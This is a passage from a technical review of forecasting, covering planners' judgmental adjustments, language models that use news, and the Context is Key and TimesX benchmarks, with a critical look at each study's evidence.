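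A simpler rule would be to ban increases. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, this would have raised the manufacturers' gain from 3.6 percentage points to about 9. Fildes and Goodwin put the new gain at over 20 points, but their figure appears to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. A ban would also prevent the good increases, and Fildes and Goodwin consider it unrealistic for most companies.

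They recommend instead that planners record a reason for every change and look up similar past promotions before making a new change. For an experiment with Lee and other colleagues, they had built software that displays such promotions. Looking up similar promotions addresses the habit of relying on the last one, but it requires records that the four companies did not have.

Later evidence from more companies is no more favourable to planners' adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. But *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, found that letting staff override the forecasts used for ordering stock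 raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. Higher profits don't necessarily mean the forecasts were more accurate, because running out of a part can cost more than storing an extra one.

### Language models on the same series

In *Human vs Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2023) gave 24 sales series from an Australian food company to 123 business students, five language models and one of the company's experts. Each had to forecast the next period using past sales, a statistical forecast and a note of whether there would be a promotion. The table gives the median percentage error, which for the students is the average of their individual medians.

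| Forecaster | With a promotion | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Company expert | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Students | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 10.3% | 5.2% |
| Bing | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| Bard | 19.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama 2 | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 35.8% | 4.5% |

Every language model did better than the students when there was no promotion and worse when there was one. Only seven series had no promotion, and each model answered once per series. The overall differences between the students and ChatGPT-4, Bing and Bard were not statistically significant.

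The experiment also tests for double counting, because the statistical forecast already included the promotion in nine of the 17 promotion series. In the other eight, the students raised the forecast by roughly 1,300 units on average. When the promotion was already included, their average change was about −10 units. ChatGPT-4's averages were almost the same, at about 1,300 and −16, and it raised all eight forecasts that had left the promotion out. Bard gave usable answers for only five of those eight, leaving four unchanged and lowering the fifth.

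The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, but the models date from August 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. More recent work tests language models on the planner's task but doesn't compare them with planners. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) tested whether models could judge if a forecast was reasonable, given the sales history and the dates of promotions. The best F1 score was 0.84, but all the models were worst at detecting that a forecast lacked a spike for a coming promotion when earlier promotions had clearly raised sales, and catching this omission is one of the main reasons to have a planner check the forecast.

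*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the travel company Trip.com in which a language model adjusts forecasts, following much of the advice given to human planners. The model has to record evidence for each change, look up the same holiday in earlier years, and leave the forecast alone if it already reflects the event. For ticket sales on one Chinese air route during the 2026 Spring Festival, the system cut the error of the foundation model TimesFM from 263% to 33%, largely by replacing the forecast, day by day, with the previous year's festival sales. A planner could have done the same with a spreadsheet, but Liao and colleagues did not test that simpler method.

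## Language models that read the news before forecasting

EventCast's language model read notes about one company's promotions, nearly all of them relevant to its sales. News is harder to use. A forecaster of Australian electricity demand can find hundreds of thousands of articles, but very few help predict tomorrow's demand. *From News to Forecast* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches the articles, picks out the relevant ones and uses them to write the forecast. Many later systems work similarly.

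### From articles to a forecast

Llama 2, the language model that makes the forecasts, works on text, so the team wrote the numbers out as text. The model splits each number into digits and predicts them one at a time. If the series so far is 123, the probability that the next value is 456 is

P(456 | 123) = P(4 | 123) × P(5 | 123, 4) × P(6 | 123, 45)

When the prompt also contains news, each of these probabilities depends on the news as well as on the past values. Llama 2 can continue a list of numbers without further training, but it has not learned how news relates to a particular series. The team therefore fine-tuned it on past prompts paired with what happened next. Preparing a prompt takes three steps:

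1. A program gathers articles by date and region. For electricity and the exchange rate, the collection held 380,560 articles, mainly from the Australian site news.com.au.
2. A second language model, GPT-4 Turbo, lists the kinds of events that could raise or lower the series and selects articles that fit. It labels each effect as long-term, short-term or immediate, and adds the region and a brief reason.
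3. The system combines the selected news and reasons with the recent values, the type of day and the weather.

For example, the prompt for New South Wales on 10 November 2019 included two items about bushfires. One came with the explanation that the fires would affect demand through lost infrastructure, firefighting and emergency communications. Lost infrastructure lowers demand and the other two raise it, so the direction of any change was unclear from this item. Llama 2 had to learn the direction and size from similar days in its training data.

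After each round of training, another GPT-4 Turbo agent reviews the forecasts for a validation sample. It receives the errors, the selected articles and all the other news, and looks for missed articles that could explain a bad forecast. It then revises the selection rules for the next round. Some of its explanations are far-fetched. It listed the launch of Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign as missed news for the Australian dollar, and a Saudi climate pledge as missed news for a day when the forecast was exactly right. Demand planners can also find a reason for almost any movement in sales.

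Later systems change parts of this process. *CompEvo* (2026) replaces the single set of selection rules with competing agents whose strategies evolve according to how well the forecasts do. In *Unlocking the Value of Text*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) store explanations of past forecasting errors and add the most similar one to each new prompt. *ElecLoad* (2026) analyzes how the effects of several events will vary over the forecast period, then forecasts that period either all at once or in segments.

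### Errors with and without news

Wang and colleagues tested their system on four series. In each case the model received a history only as long as the forecast.

| Series | Period | Interval | Forecast length | Articles selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand in Australian states | 2019–2021 | half-hour | 1 day | 3,655 |
| Australian dollar exchange rate | 2018–2022 | day | 7 days | 4,383 |
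| Bitcoin price | January 2019–June 2021 | day | 7 days | 2,616 |
| Road traffic in California | 2015–2016 | hour | 1 day | 2,109 |

They fine-tuned Llama 2 on four kinds of prompt. All four included the calendar and other background data, such as weather data for the electricity forecasts. The table gives the RMSE for each.

| Prompt | Electricity (MW) | Exchange rate | Bitcoin | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
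| Numbers only | 337.1 | 0.00780 | $4,460 | 0.0455 |
| Sentences, no news | 336.4 | 0.00741 | $3,870 | 0.0444 |
| Sentences, unselected news | 407.9 | 0.00828 | $4,020 | 0.0489 |
| Sentences, selected news | 280.4 | 0.00646 | $3,670 | 0.0422 |

Selected news lowered the error by 17% for electricity, 13% for the exchange rate and 5% for both Bitcoin and traffic, compared with the same sentences without news. Unselected news raised the error for every series, by 4 to 21%.

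For electricity, news worked best when combined with the weather and calendar data. Selected news alone gave an RMSE of 330.8 MW, only slightly better than the weather and calendar data alone. This is plausible because the effect of a heatwave warning or a lockdown depends on the temperature and the day of the week.

The team also compared the system with ten other forecasting methods that had the background data but no news. On electricity, the best of them had an MAE of 220 MW. Llama 2 had an MAE of 206 MW without news and 181 MW with it, so news accounted for nearly two-thirds of its lead over that method. On traffic, eight of the ten methods had a lower RMSE than Llama 2 with news. Wang and colleagues attribute this to regional news rarely covering what happens on individual roads.

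The team did not report a no-change forecast, the natural benchmark for an exchange rate or the price of Bitcoin. For Bitcoin, the RMSE of the best method without news was within $10 of the system's. The electricity tests used a history of only one day, which excludes the same weekday of the previous week. Both EDF's model and most simple seasonal methods use that day. The tests also included no model that adapts to its recent errors, as EDF's Kalman filter did during lockdown.

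### Revising the selection rules

The next table shows how the RMSE changed as the second agent revised the rules.

| Selection | Electricity (MW) | Exchange rate | Bitcoin | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 336.4 | 0.00741 | $3,870 | 0.0444 |
| First | 313.9 | 0.00661 | $4,120 | 0.0436 |
| Second | 287.4 | 0.00646 | $3,670 | 0.0436 |
| Third | 303.0 | 0.00769 | $3,750 | 0.0422 |
| Fourth | 280.4 | 0.00660 | – | – |

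The team's main results use the best round for each series, so they overstate the system's accuracy if the team chose that round by looking at these errors. The choice makes only a modest difference, though. Always using the second round would still have lowered the error by 15% for electricity, 13% for the exchange rate, 5% for Bitcoin and 2% for traffic.

The swings from one round to the next are a bigger concern, because the errors should fall and then level off if the agent is steadily finding missing information. The third round raised the exchange-rate error above the level without news, and the fourth brought it back down. For Bitcoin, the first selection of news produced a larger error than using no news. Wang and colleagues did not report how much the error varies between training runs on the same articles, so chance may explain part of the gains.

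### Longer articles and fewer revisions

A successor, *From Long News to Accurate Forecast* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, June 2026), used the earlier news collection and three of its four series, with Bitcoin prices from another source. Each forecast came with 27 to 38 articles on average. Their combined length reached 600,000 characters in the longest case, which is too much for many language models to take in at once.

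Their system summarizes the articles and gives more space to the more useful ones. To measure an article's usefulness, the team compared forecasts made with a heavily shortened version and a nearly complete one:

usefulness = (RMSE with heavy shortening − RMSE with light shortening) / RMSE without news

A small language model predicts this score from the article itself. A second small model ranks the articles that the reviewing agent proposes to add, so the system no longer accepts every suggestion. Both models are trained on past data, and the selection rules stay fixed during live forecasting.

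The ranking reduced the average number of steps needed to reach a target error by 25%, from 2.22 to 1.67, where each step means adding one article and forecasting again. The reduction was 38% for Bitcoin but only 3% for traffic.

The team also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives the RMSE, and the first row shows the best method that used only past values.

| Method | Electricity | Exchange rate | Bitcoin | Traffic |
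|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best history-only method | 374.55 | 7.09 | 1,156.65 | 34.87 |
| System without news | 1,171.16 | 28.70 | 1,107.52 | 36.88 |
| System with news, ordinary summaries | 697.13 | 7.35 | 2,008.36 | 40.41 |
| Full system | 381.58 | 5.86 | 886.58 | 34.66 |

Most of the apparent benefit of news for electricity and the exchange rate, where it cut the error by 67% and 80%, comes from a very weak starting point. Without news, the system's error was three times that of the best history-only method for electricity and four times for the exchange rate. Its exchange-rate error without news, 28.70, was about 4% of the rate, which is very large for a one-week forecast. Comparing the full system with the best history-only method is more informative. The full system's error was 17% lower for the exchange rate and 23% lower for Bitcoin, but about the same for traffic. For electricity the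 ranking is unclear because the paper reports two errors for the full system, one slightly higher than that of the best history-only method and the other, 372.32, slightly lower.

Poor summaries could make forecasts worse than using no news. With ordinary summaries, the error was 81% higher than without news for Bitcoin and 10% higher for traffic. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model directly on the same text, much as Wang and colleagues had done, but it was less accurate than the best history-only method on all four series. This casts some doubt on how well the 2024 results would generalize.

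The team's own examples raise doubts about what the ranking model learned. One forecast covered the Australian dollar from 31 May to 6 June 2019, a week in which the Reserve Bank of Australia cut interest rates. Out of ten articles, the model ranked one about climate protesters in Melbourne first and one about possible rate cuts last. Adding the protest article reduced the error from 10.0 to 2.14, which the team presents as a success. It is hard to see how news of the protest could help predict the currency. Changing almost any text in the prompt can change a language model's forecast, and here the change probably reduced the error by chance.

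### Irrelevant text

A selection agent can still let through a lot of irrelevant news. In *EVENTTSF*, Ge, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a forecasting model that matches each stretch of a series with a description of the events in it. One of their seven datasets, Traffic-News, came from Wang and colleagues. Ge and colleagues judged about 87% of its event descriptions to be background news with no direct relevance to the series, though they did not explain how they decided this.

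The figure is more striking because an agent seems to have already selected this news. The example that Ge and colleagues print has the familiar long-term, short-term and immediate labels. The example is about electricity demand in New South Wales, not traffic, and its news items cover a lithium plant in Western Australia, a heatwave in South Australia and a downpour in Perth. The dataset contains half-hourly values from 2019 and 2020, whereas Wang and colleagues' traffic data were hourly and ended in 2016. The "traffic" series is therefore probably mislabelled electricity demand.

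On this dataset, their model had an RMSE of 0.627 with the news. All seven standard history-only models listed did better, and the best had an RMSE of 0.405. But their model did better than the history-only models at forecasting taxi drop-offs near the Barclays Center, an arena in New York. Its MAE was 0.231, against 0.403 for the best history-only model. The text for the taxi forecasts was little more than the names of scheduled events, about four words on average compared with 280 for the news.

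Part of this contrast comes from what a forecaster could know in advance. The model receives descriptions of events in the period it is forecasting. A real forecaster could know an arena's schedule ahead of time, but in three of the other datasets the text states whether it actually rained, so the large average gains in the paper overstate what a real forecaster could achieve. The paper's news example for 3 January 2019 also includes a report from 17:57 that day. Even with news from the forecast period, the model was not competitive on that dataset.

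Irrelevant text makes forecasts worse because a model fitted to limited data finds patterns in the text that do not recur. In an ordinary regression with n past examples, each irrelevant input adds roughly 1/n of the noise variance to the average squared error of new forecasts. With 1,000 examples, 200 irrelevant inputs raise the squared error by about 20%. Language models do not follow this formula exactly, but they too have few examples from which to learn how a given type of news affects a given series. Wang and colleagues add that long prompts can themselves reduce a language model's performance.

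A specialist source can reduce the problem. *NSW-EPNews* (2025) pairs electricity prices in New South Wales with ten years of articles from WattClarity, a site devoted to the Australian electricity market. However, a specialist site may be slower to report a lockdown or another event that starts outside the industry.

### How quickly news loses its value

Even relevant news is useful only until its effect appears in the data. Stock prices are an extreme case, because traders react within minutes. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) studied forecasts of US stock returns based on Dow Jones headlines between 2004 and 2025. Two language models, RoBERTa and Llama 2, turned each headline into a list of numbers, and a regression used these numbers to predict the return from the next market opening to the one after.

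He measured predictive value by the covariance between forecasts and returns, which is higher when the stocks with better forecasts later do better. The table shows this covariance multiplied by a million.

| Trading day after the news | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Fifth | 0.05 | 0.13 |

More than three-quarters of the signal was gone by the second day. The part linked to the type of event just reported faded fastest, falling between the first and fifth days from 0.72 to 0.03 in RoBERTa's forecasts and from 0.77 to 0.01 in Llama 2's. Most of Llama 2's remaining signal came from lasting characteristics of the company, which earlier news had already described.

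Much of the price movement happened before investors could act on a forecast. When analysts upgraded a stock, then by the first market opening at which an investor could use the forecast, its price had already risen 2.31% relative to other stocks in the news. After that opening, it rose another 0.22% over the first day and 0.27% over the first ten days. Prices continued to drift for about 20 trading days after news about the smallest companies, but for no more than two days after news about large ones.

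A simple event label held most of the useful information. Each headline fell into one of 873 categories, such as an analyst downgrade, and the forecast was the average return after past news in that category. These forecasts had a rank correlation of 3.33% with actual returns, compared with 2.67% for Llama 2 and 2.41% for RoBERTa. Adding Llama 2's reading of the details to the category averages raised the correlation only to 3.54%. The language models did much better than the categories on revenue news, where the labels hardly distinguished good outcomes from bad ones.

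This rate of decay does not apply directly to electricity demand, which a lockdown can change for weeks. Currencies and Bitcoin are more comparable to stocks, which makes the gains in *From News to Forecast* look surprisingly large. The category forecasts in He's study explained less than 0.1% of the variation in next-day stock returns, whereas selected news reduced the average squared error of Llama 2's seven-day exchange-rate forecasts by 24%. Some of that reduction made up for a weak starting point, since Llama 2 without news was less accurate than the best rival without news. Errors for each of the seven days would help show whether news had a real effect, because such an effect should be strongest on the first day.

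### Event days and remembered outcomes

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues reported errors separately for event days. The 2024 paper plots electricity forecasts for three examples, including a Sydney lockdown, and the forecasts with news are closer to actual demand. The team chose these examples after the fact, so they illustrate how news can improve a forecast but don't show how often it does.

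For electricity, selected news reduced the RMSE by 17%, the MAE by 12% and the MAPE by only 3%. RMSE gives the most weight to large errors, so news may have helped mainly on days when the forecast would otherwise have been badly wrong. But the same pattern would appear if news helped mainly in the most populous states, where errors in megawatts are larger but percentage errors need not be. Reporting errors separately for each state and for days with major events would distinguish the two explanations.

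Many of the outcomes could also have been in the models' training data. Wang and colleagues extended two of the series to reduce this risk, but Llama 2's training text runs to September 2022, as He notes, and nearly all of the test data are older than that. Memorized prices or demand would help Llama 2 both with and without news, because both kinds of prompt include the date, so memorization doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two. Hindsight in selecting articles is a more serious problem, because it can improve only the forecasts that use news. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, may have favoured articles whose importance became clear only later. The successor used DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, to select and summarize news from the same years.

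He found signs of such memory in Llama 2. Its advantage over RoBERTa came mainly from what it captured about companies from earlier coverage. That advantage largely disappeared from 2021 onward and did not return after its training data ended. A calculation that allowed for remembered outcomes could reproduce this pattern. When he repeated the main tests with a model trained only on text from before the sample began, event categories still accounted for most of the next-day predictability. The finding that event news fades quickly therefore does not depend on memory.

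*Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) largely avoids the problem, because the prices it tests against date from 19 May to 30 September 2026. It compares day-ahead forecasts for the Australian states of New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania. Adding simple counts, mainly of the number of articles, reduced the MAE by a statistically significant 3.6%. None of the four ways of using the articles' content improved on those counts. Using details extracted by a language model raised the error by 11%, and using embeddings raised it by 1%, although neither increase was statistically significant. Replacing the current articles with those available 28 days earlier made no significant difference to the embedding version, which suggests that it had learned little from the day's news.

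## Two tests of forecasting with written context: Context is Key and TimesX

When news doesn't improve a forecast, either the news had little to do with the series or the model failed to use it. Two benchmarks, or standard sets of forecasting tasks, address this problem in opposite ways. Williams and colleagues (2025) wrote the text for every task in Context is Key themselves, so that nobody could forecast well without it. The best language models beat all the numerical methods on these tasks by a wide margin. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced TimesX, a benchmark built from real series and real news. On TimesX, language models with text did no better than a good numerical forecaster without it.

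### A cash machine closed for eight days

One Context is Key task uses daily withdrawals from a cash machine in England. The forecaster receives the past withdrawals, the dates to forecast and a short note that the building housing the machine will be closed for eight days from 5 September 1997. The researchers invented the closure and edited the series to match, so withdrawals fall to about zero on those days. They also added a little random noise to the data, in case a model had memorized the originals.

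The right forecast is therefore zero from 5 to 12 September and the usual weekly pattern on the other days. A history-only forecaster will predict ordinary withdrawals throughout, because the past values contain no sign of the closure. A language model has to infer that people cannot use a machine in a closed building and work out the dates. Unlike Loki or EventCast, it doesn't need an earlier closure to learn from. The RCRPS, described earlier, is the scoring rule and gives the closed days half the total weight.

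In another task, which reverses the problem, the cash machine was out of service for seven days in every fourteen, but the text says there will be no more maintenance. The forecaster has to ignore this very regular pattern. In a third task, the text describes a three-hour heatwave that raises a city's electricity use to about five times its normal level.

The benchmark has 71 tasks, based on 2,644 series. Some of the text concerns events, and the rest describes the series, gives averages from earlier years or explains a physical relationship, such as how a fan's speed depends on its load. Eleven people reviewed the tasks and judged the text useful in about 95% of cases.

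### Scores on Context is Key

The table gives the average RCRPS, where lower is better. The last two columns cover only tasks whose text contains information about the future. These tasks are the closest to forecasting with event information. Lag-Llama and Chronos are time-series foundation models.

| Method | All tasks, with text | All tasks, without | Future information, with text | Future information, without |
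|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.159 | 0.473 | 0.075 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o | 0.274 | 0.441 | 0.121 | 0.376 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.463 | 0.305 | 0.218 | 0.236 |
| Chronos (large) | – | 0.326 | – | 0.379 |
| Lag-Llama | – | 0.327 | – | 0.292 |
| ARIMA | – | 0.475 | – | 0.350 |
| Exponential smoothing | – | 0.605 | – | 0.397 |

The text reduced Llama's error by two-thirds overall and by four-fifths on the tasks with future information. Without text, Llama and GPT-4o did worse than Chronos, so their lead came entirely from the text.

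Text could also make forecasts less accurate. Qwen, the smallest model in the table, did worse overall with text than without it. GPT-4o did well on most tasks, but in five of 355 cases it missed by at least five times the range of the actual values, which raised its average error. Llama had no misses this large.

Ashok and colleagues later tested newer models on the same tasks. The scores from this later test are comparable only with one another, since Chronos scored 0.492 in it. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.108, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.114 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.271. Without text, the three language models scored between 0.457 and 0.509. The best numerical method, Lag-Llama, scored 0.382.

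They also asked each model to explain, before forecasting, how the text should affect the forecast. In 75% of tasks, the best two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, explained the effect correctly and at least halved the error in the affected period. In many of the remaining tasks, models explained the effect correctly but failed to improve the forecast by that much. Ashok and colleagues call this the execution gap. It narrows the possible causes of failure, because a model that can explain how a closure affects withdrawals has understood the text.

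### Real series and dated events

TimesX contains 190 series. Of these, 120 measure weekly Google search interest in terms such as "flu shot", and 70 are daily commodity prices or exchange rates. A forecaster receives 96 past values and predicts the next 12, which cover 12 weeks for searches and 12 days for prices and exchange rates. To limit leakage, the main test uses only forecast periods that start on or after 1 July 2024.

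Each series comes with four kinds of text. For a forecast of the gasoline price in early September 2024, they are:

- a description of the series
- the dates of past values and the holidays in the forecast period, in this case Labor Day
- a summary of related series, including a fall in the price of Brent crude oil over the summer
- recent events, including a decision on 2 June by OPEC+, a group of oil-producing countries, to extend production cuts until September

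A forecaster still has to decide what, if anything, all this implies for the gasoline price. The cash machine note practically dictates the answer.

Liu and colleagues collected the events with a chain of language models that could search the web. The first model proposed events that might explain peaks in a series. Others checked the claims against the source pages, searched for missing details within a narrow range of dates and wrote the final descriptions, discarding about 32% of the candidates. Each forecast used the ten most recent events announced before the forecast period. The researchers checked 50 event dates by hand and found 47 exactly right, two slightly late and one a day early, which is the only kind of error that could leak future information into a forecast.

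Even with correct dates, the choice of events involves hindsight, because the search started from peaks in the series, including peaks in the test period. An event announced just before a forecast origin could have been included because a peak followed it. Any such effect would favour the language models, but their results on TimesX were still modest.

### Averaging two forecasts

The next table shows each method's MASE divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last four weeks or the last seven days. A score of 0.65 means an error 35% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

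| Method | Text | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | no | 1.000 |
| Moirai 2.0 | no | 0.722 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | no | 0.645 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | 0.708 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | yes | 0.650 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.643 |
| Average of TimesFM and Moirai | no | 0.668 |
| Average of TimesFM and GPT-4o | yes | 0.627 |
| Average of TimesFM and Gemini | yes | 0.619 |
| Gemini rewriting TimesFM's forecast | yes | 0.653 |
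| Gemini revising it by code | yes | 0.713 |
| Gemini revising it with ready-made functions | yes | 0.720 |

TimesFM, GPT-4o and Gemini were almost equally accurate, and the simple averages did best. Averaging works when two forecasts make different mistakes. If both have the same RMSE and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the RMSE of the average is smaller by a factor of

√((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging the forecasts from TimesFM and GPT-4o lowered the error by about 2.5%. Under this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.9 between their errors, so averaging can help even when the errors of two forecasts are very similar.

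The best score in the table, 0.619, may be wrong. In the paper's detailed results, the average of TimesFM and Gemini has the same error as Gemini alone, to three decimal places, for at least 16 commodities, including aluminium, coffee and Brent oil. A true average would not match one of its components every time, so Gemini's own results were probably used in place of the average for these series. The figures for GPT-4o do not show this problem. On the search series, the Gemini average does differ from Gemini alone, and it was among the best three of 13 methods in all 12 subject areas. The results therefore still support averaging, though the exact score is doubtful.

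The gain from averaging also doesn't show that the news helped, because averaging two different models' forecasts can reduce error regardless of what text one of them was given. The average of TimesFM and Moirai, neither of which takes text as input, was worse than TimesFM alone, but Moirai was too weak for a fair comparison. A better test would average TimesFM's forecasts with forecasts Gemini made without being given the events.

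Language models did slightly better on probability forecasts. GPT-4o had a CRPS of 0.258 and TimesFM 0.293. Liu and colleagues built each distribution by running a method ten times. A method that gives the same answer every time shows no spread, so this test may understate how well the numerical models can express uncertainty.

### Revising a numerical forecast

An alternative to averaging two forecasts is to have a language model read the numerical forecast and change it where the text gives a reason, as a demand planner does. On TimesX, Gemini changed TimesFM's forecasts in three ways: by rewriting the numbers, by choosing from 13 ready-made adjustments such as shifting or scaling, and by writing code. All three made the forecasts worse on average.

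A few very bad revisions caused much of the added error. For searches about Black Friday deals, TimesFM had a relative error of 0.552. Revision by code raised it to 1.594, although rewriting the numbers lowered it to 0.374. For the price of diammonium phosphate, a fertilizer, revision by code raised the error from 0.818 to 3.869. Liu and colleagues suspect that random variation in the language model's answers is part of the cause, and that revision often disrupts the original forecast's pattern over time.

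On Context is Key, 13 of the 17 language models that Ashok and colleagues tested did better by correcting numerical forecasts they were given than by forecasting from scratch. The best version of this method lowered GPT-5.2's error from 0.271 to 0.167. The strongest forecasters gained little or nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error fell from 0.114 to 0.110, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 0.108 to 0.110.

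The remedies that helped on TimesX resemble the advice given to human planners. Liu and colleagues tested them on the last three forecasts for each series. Gemini's rewritten forecasts had an error of 0.782, compared with 0.750 for TimesFM alone. Showing Gemini one earlier forecast from the same series, with its outcome, lowered the error to 0.737. Also letting Gemini leave the forecast unchanged when unsure lowered the error to 0.707, slightly better than the simple average's 0.712. On Context is Key, one worked example improved 14 of 16 models and cut GPT-4o's error by 48%.

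### What the events added

To find out which text mattered, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini different combinations.

| Text given to Gemini 2.0 Flash | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0.787 |
| Description and calendar | 0.670 |
| Description, calendar and related series | 0.674 |
| Description, calendar and events | 0.674 |
| All four | 0.650 |

The calendar accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. Adding events to the calendar alone did not improve the forecasts. When Gemini had both the calendar and the related series, adding events lowered its error by 3.6%, from 0.674 to 0.650. This last comparison is TimesX's most direct measure of how much event information helped.

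Liu and colleagues suggest that events and related series help to interpret each other. For example, news of a cut in oil production is more useful if the forecaster can see how far crude oil prices have already moved. All three language models did best with the full set of text, so the pattern is probably not limited to Gemini.

Text had a clear advantage in shopping, currencies and three groups of industrial materials: raw and construction materials, specialty materials, and strategic and high-value materials. For searches about Christmas gifts, TimesFM had an error of 0.306, while the three language models had errors between 0.098 and 0.120. The likely reason is that a history of 96 weeks contains at most two Christmases, but the language models were given the dates and had learned in training when people buy presents.

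Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage in materials and currencies to policy changes described in the events. A simpler explanation is that the language models predicted little change. Suppose a price follows a random walk, so its past moves don't help predict its next one. A no-change forecast then uses a price between one and 12 days old, while the seasonal naive forecast uses prices seven days old for the first week and 14 days old for the remaining five days. The typical error grows with the square root of the price's age, so the no-change forecast would have a relative error of about 0.79 without any information about events. For aluminium, the three language models scored between 0.78 and 0.80, while TimesFM scored 0.87.

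The evidence on whether more events help Gemini is mixed. Gemini beat TimesFM on specialty materials, which had the fewest events (about 29 per series), and lost on public health, which had the most (about 119). But across individual series, Gemini tended to do better against TimesFM when there was more event text. The results don't include a no-change forecast, which would help settle the question.

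### Errors before and after the training cutoff

TimesX also measures how much language models benefit from having seen the test period in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 have training data up to about June 2024, so Liu and colleagues compared relative errors on the 120 search series before and after that date.

| Model | Before June 2024 | After | Increase reported |
|---|---|---|---|
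| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.514 | 0.594 | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.606 | 0.681 | 12.4% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.563 | 0.573 | 1.8% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.7% |

The numerical models serve as a control. Their small increases suggest that the later period was not much harder to forecast, so the language models had probably relied on their training data.

The effect is large enough to change which model is more accurate. Gemini was about 9% more accurate than TimesFM before the cutoff and about 4% less accurate after it. Anyone who tested the two only on older data would have concluded that reading text gave Gemini the advantage. The comparison can't show whether the models remembered the search figures or just knew more about events in the earlier period. In either case, they had an advantage a real forecaster would not have.

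Leakage is less of a concern for the main result on Context is Key, because the same language models did badly without the text and could not have memorized a closure that the researchers invented.

### Why the ranking reverses

Liu and colleagues ran the same three methods on both benchmarks. The table gives the methods' scaled errors. For Context is Key, the table includes only tasks with information about the future.

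| Method | Context is Key | TimesX |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5, numbers only | 0.70 | 0.645 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with text | 0.32 | 0.650 |
| Gemini revising TimesFM by code | 0.24 | 0.713 |

The order is exactly reversed. In many of the Context is Key tasks, the researchers changed the series according to a rule and stated the rule in the text. A model can apply it by setting the values for eight days to zero or multiplying the values for three hours by five, and code is well suited to such changes. No comparable rule links a decision by OPEC+ to the gasoline price three months later.

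Liu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like Context is Key greatly overstate how well language models forecast compared with numerical models. In *What If TSF*, Jang, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that people usually describe future events in words, without the exact sizes and durations that some of the tasks supply.

Williams and colleagues have a good reason for their design. If the text might be useless, researchers can't tell from a poor result whether the model failed to understand it. Precise notices also exist outside benchmarks. A bank often knows when a building will close, and a retailer knows the dates and discounts of its next sale. EventCast's large gains during promotions came from this kind of information.

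But a benchmark in which nearly all the text is relevant does not penalize a model for relying on all of it. Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o would also rely on less relevant text when forecasting unemployment in an American county. Its error was 0.058 when they gave it figures for the county's own state, and 0.056 when they labelled the same figures as another state's. GPT-4o relied on the figures just as heavily in the second case, even though the label gave it good reason not to. The test used only five examples, but the same behavior would make forecasts less accurate on TimesX, where a forecast may come with ten news items of doubtful relevance.

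The benchmarks also average over different situations. The text matters in almost all of Context is Key's cases, while TimesX mixes such cases with ordinary periods, so its average can hide a large gain in the few cases where the text helps. A language model could be very useful when a relevant event is coming and still do no better than TimesFM over the year. Reporting errors separately for periods with major events would test this directly, but Liu and colleagues do not do so. They recommend using both kinds of benchmark.

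Better text can also change the result. Liu and colleagues replaced the event descriptions for the nine series in an older benchmark, Time-MMD, with new ones collected by their own method. Gemini's relative error fell from 0.906 to 0.840, with lower errors on five series, higher errors on three and no difference on one. The test period ended before Gemini's training cutoff, so hindsight in choosing the new events may have helped.

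Newer language models have not consistently done better on TimesX. For forecasts from January 2025 onwards, GPT-5 had a lower error than GPT-4o (0.61 against 0.65). But Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher error than Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.75 against 0.66), and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a higher error than DeepSeek-V3 (0.78 against 0.72). All of these models are much weaker than those of late 2026. A stronger model might be much better at recognizing which news to ignore, so the tie with TimesFM may not last.

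### Forecasts under a stated scenario

*What If TSF* tests forecasting with text that falls between an exact instruction and a large collection of news. Each task provides past values, a summary of past events and one or two sentences about what may happen next. The text describes changes in the factors that influence the series but doesn't state the outcome. The forecaster predicts whether the series will rise, fall or stay the same. The benchmark has 5,352 tasks on politics, society, energy and the economy.

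Some of the tasks also have a counterfactual version, which keeps the same history but edits the scenario to imply the opposite direction. A model that only continues the past trend will give the same answer to both.

| Method | Correct direction, short term | Correct direction, long term | Correct direction, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.3% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
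| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.8% | 73.4% | 79.7% |
| Chronos-Bolt, numbers only | 52.9% | 52.6% | – |
| Exponential smoothing, numbers only | 52.0% | 53.5% | – |

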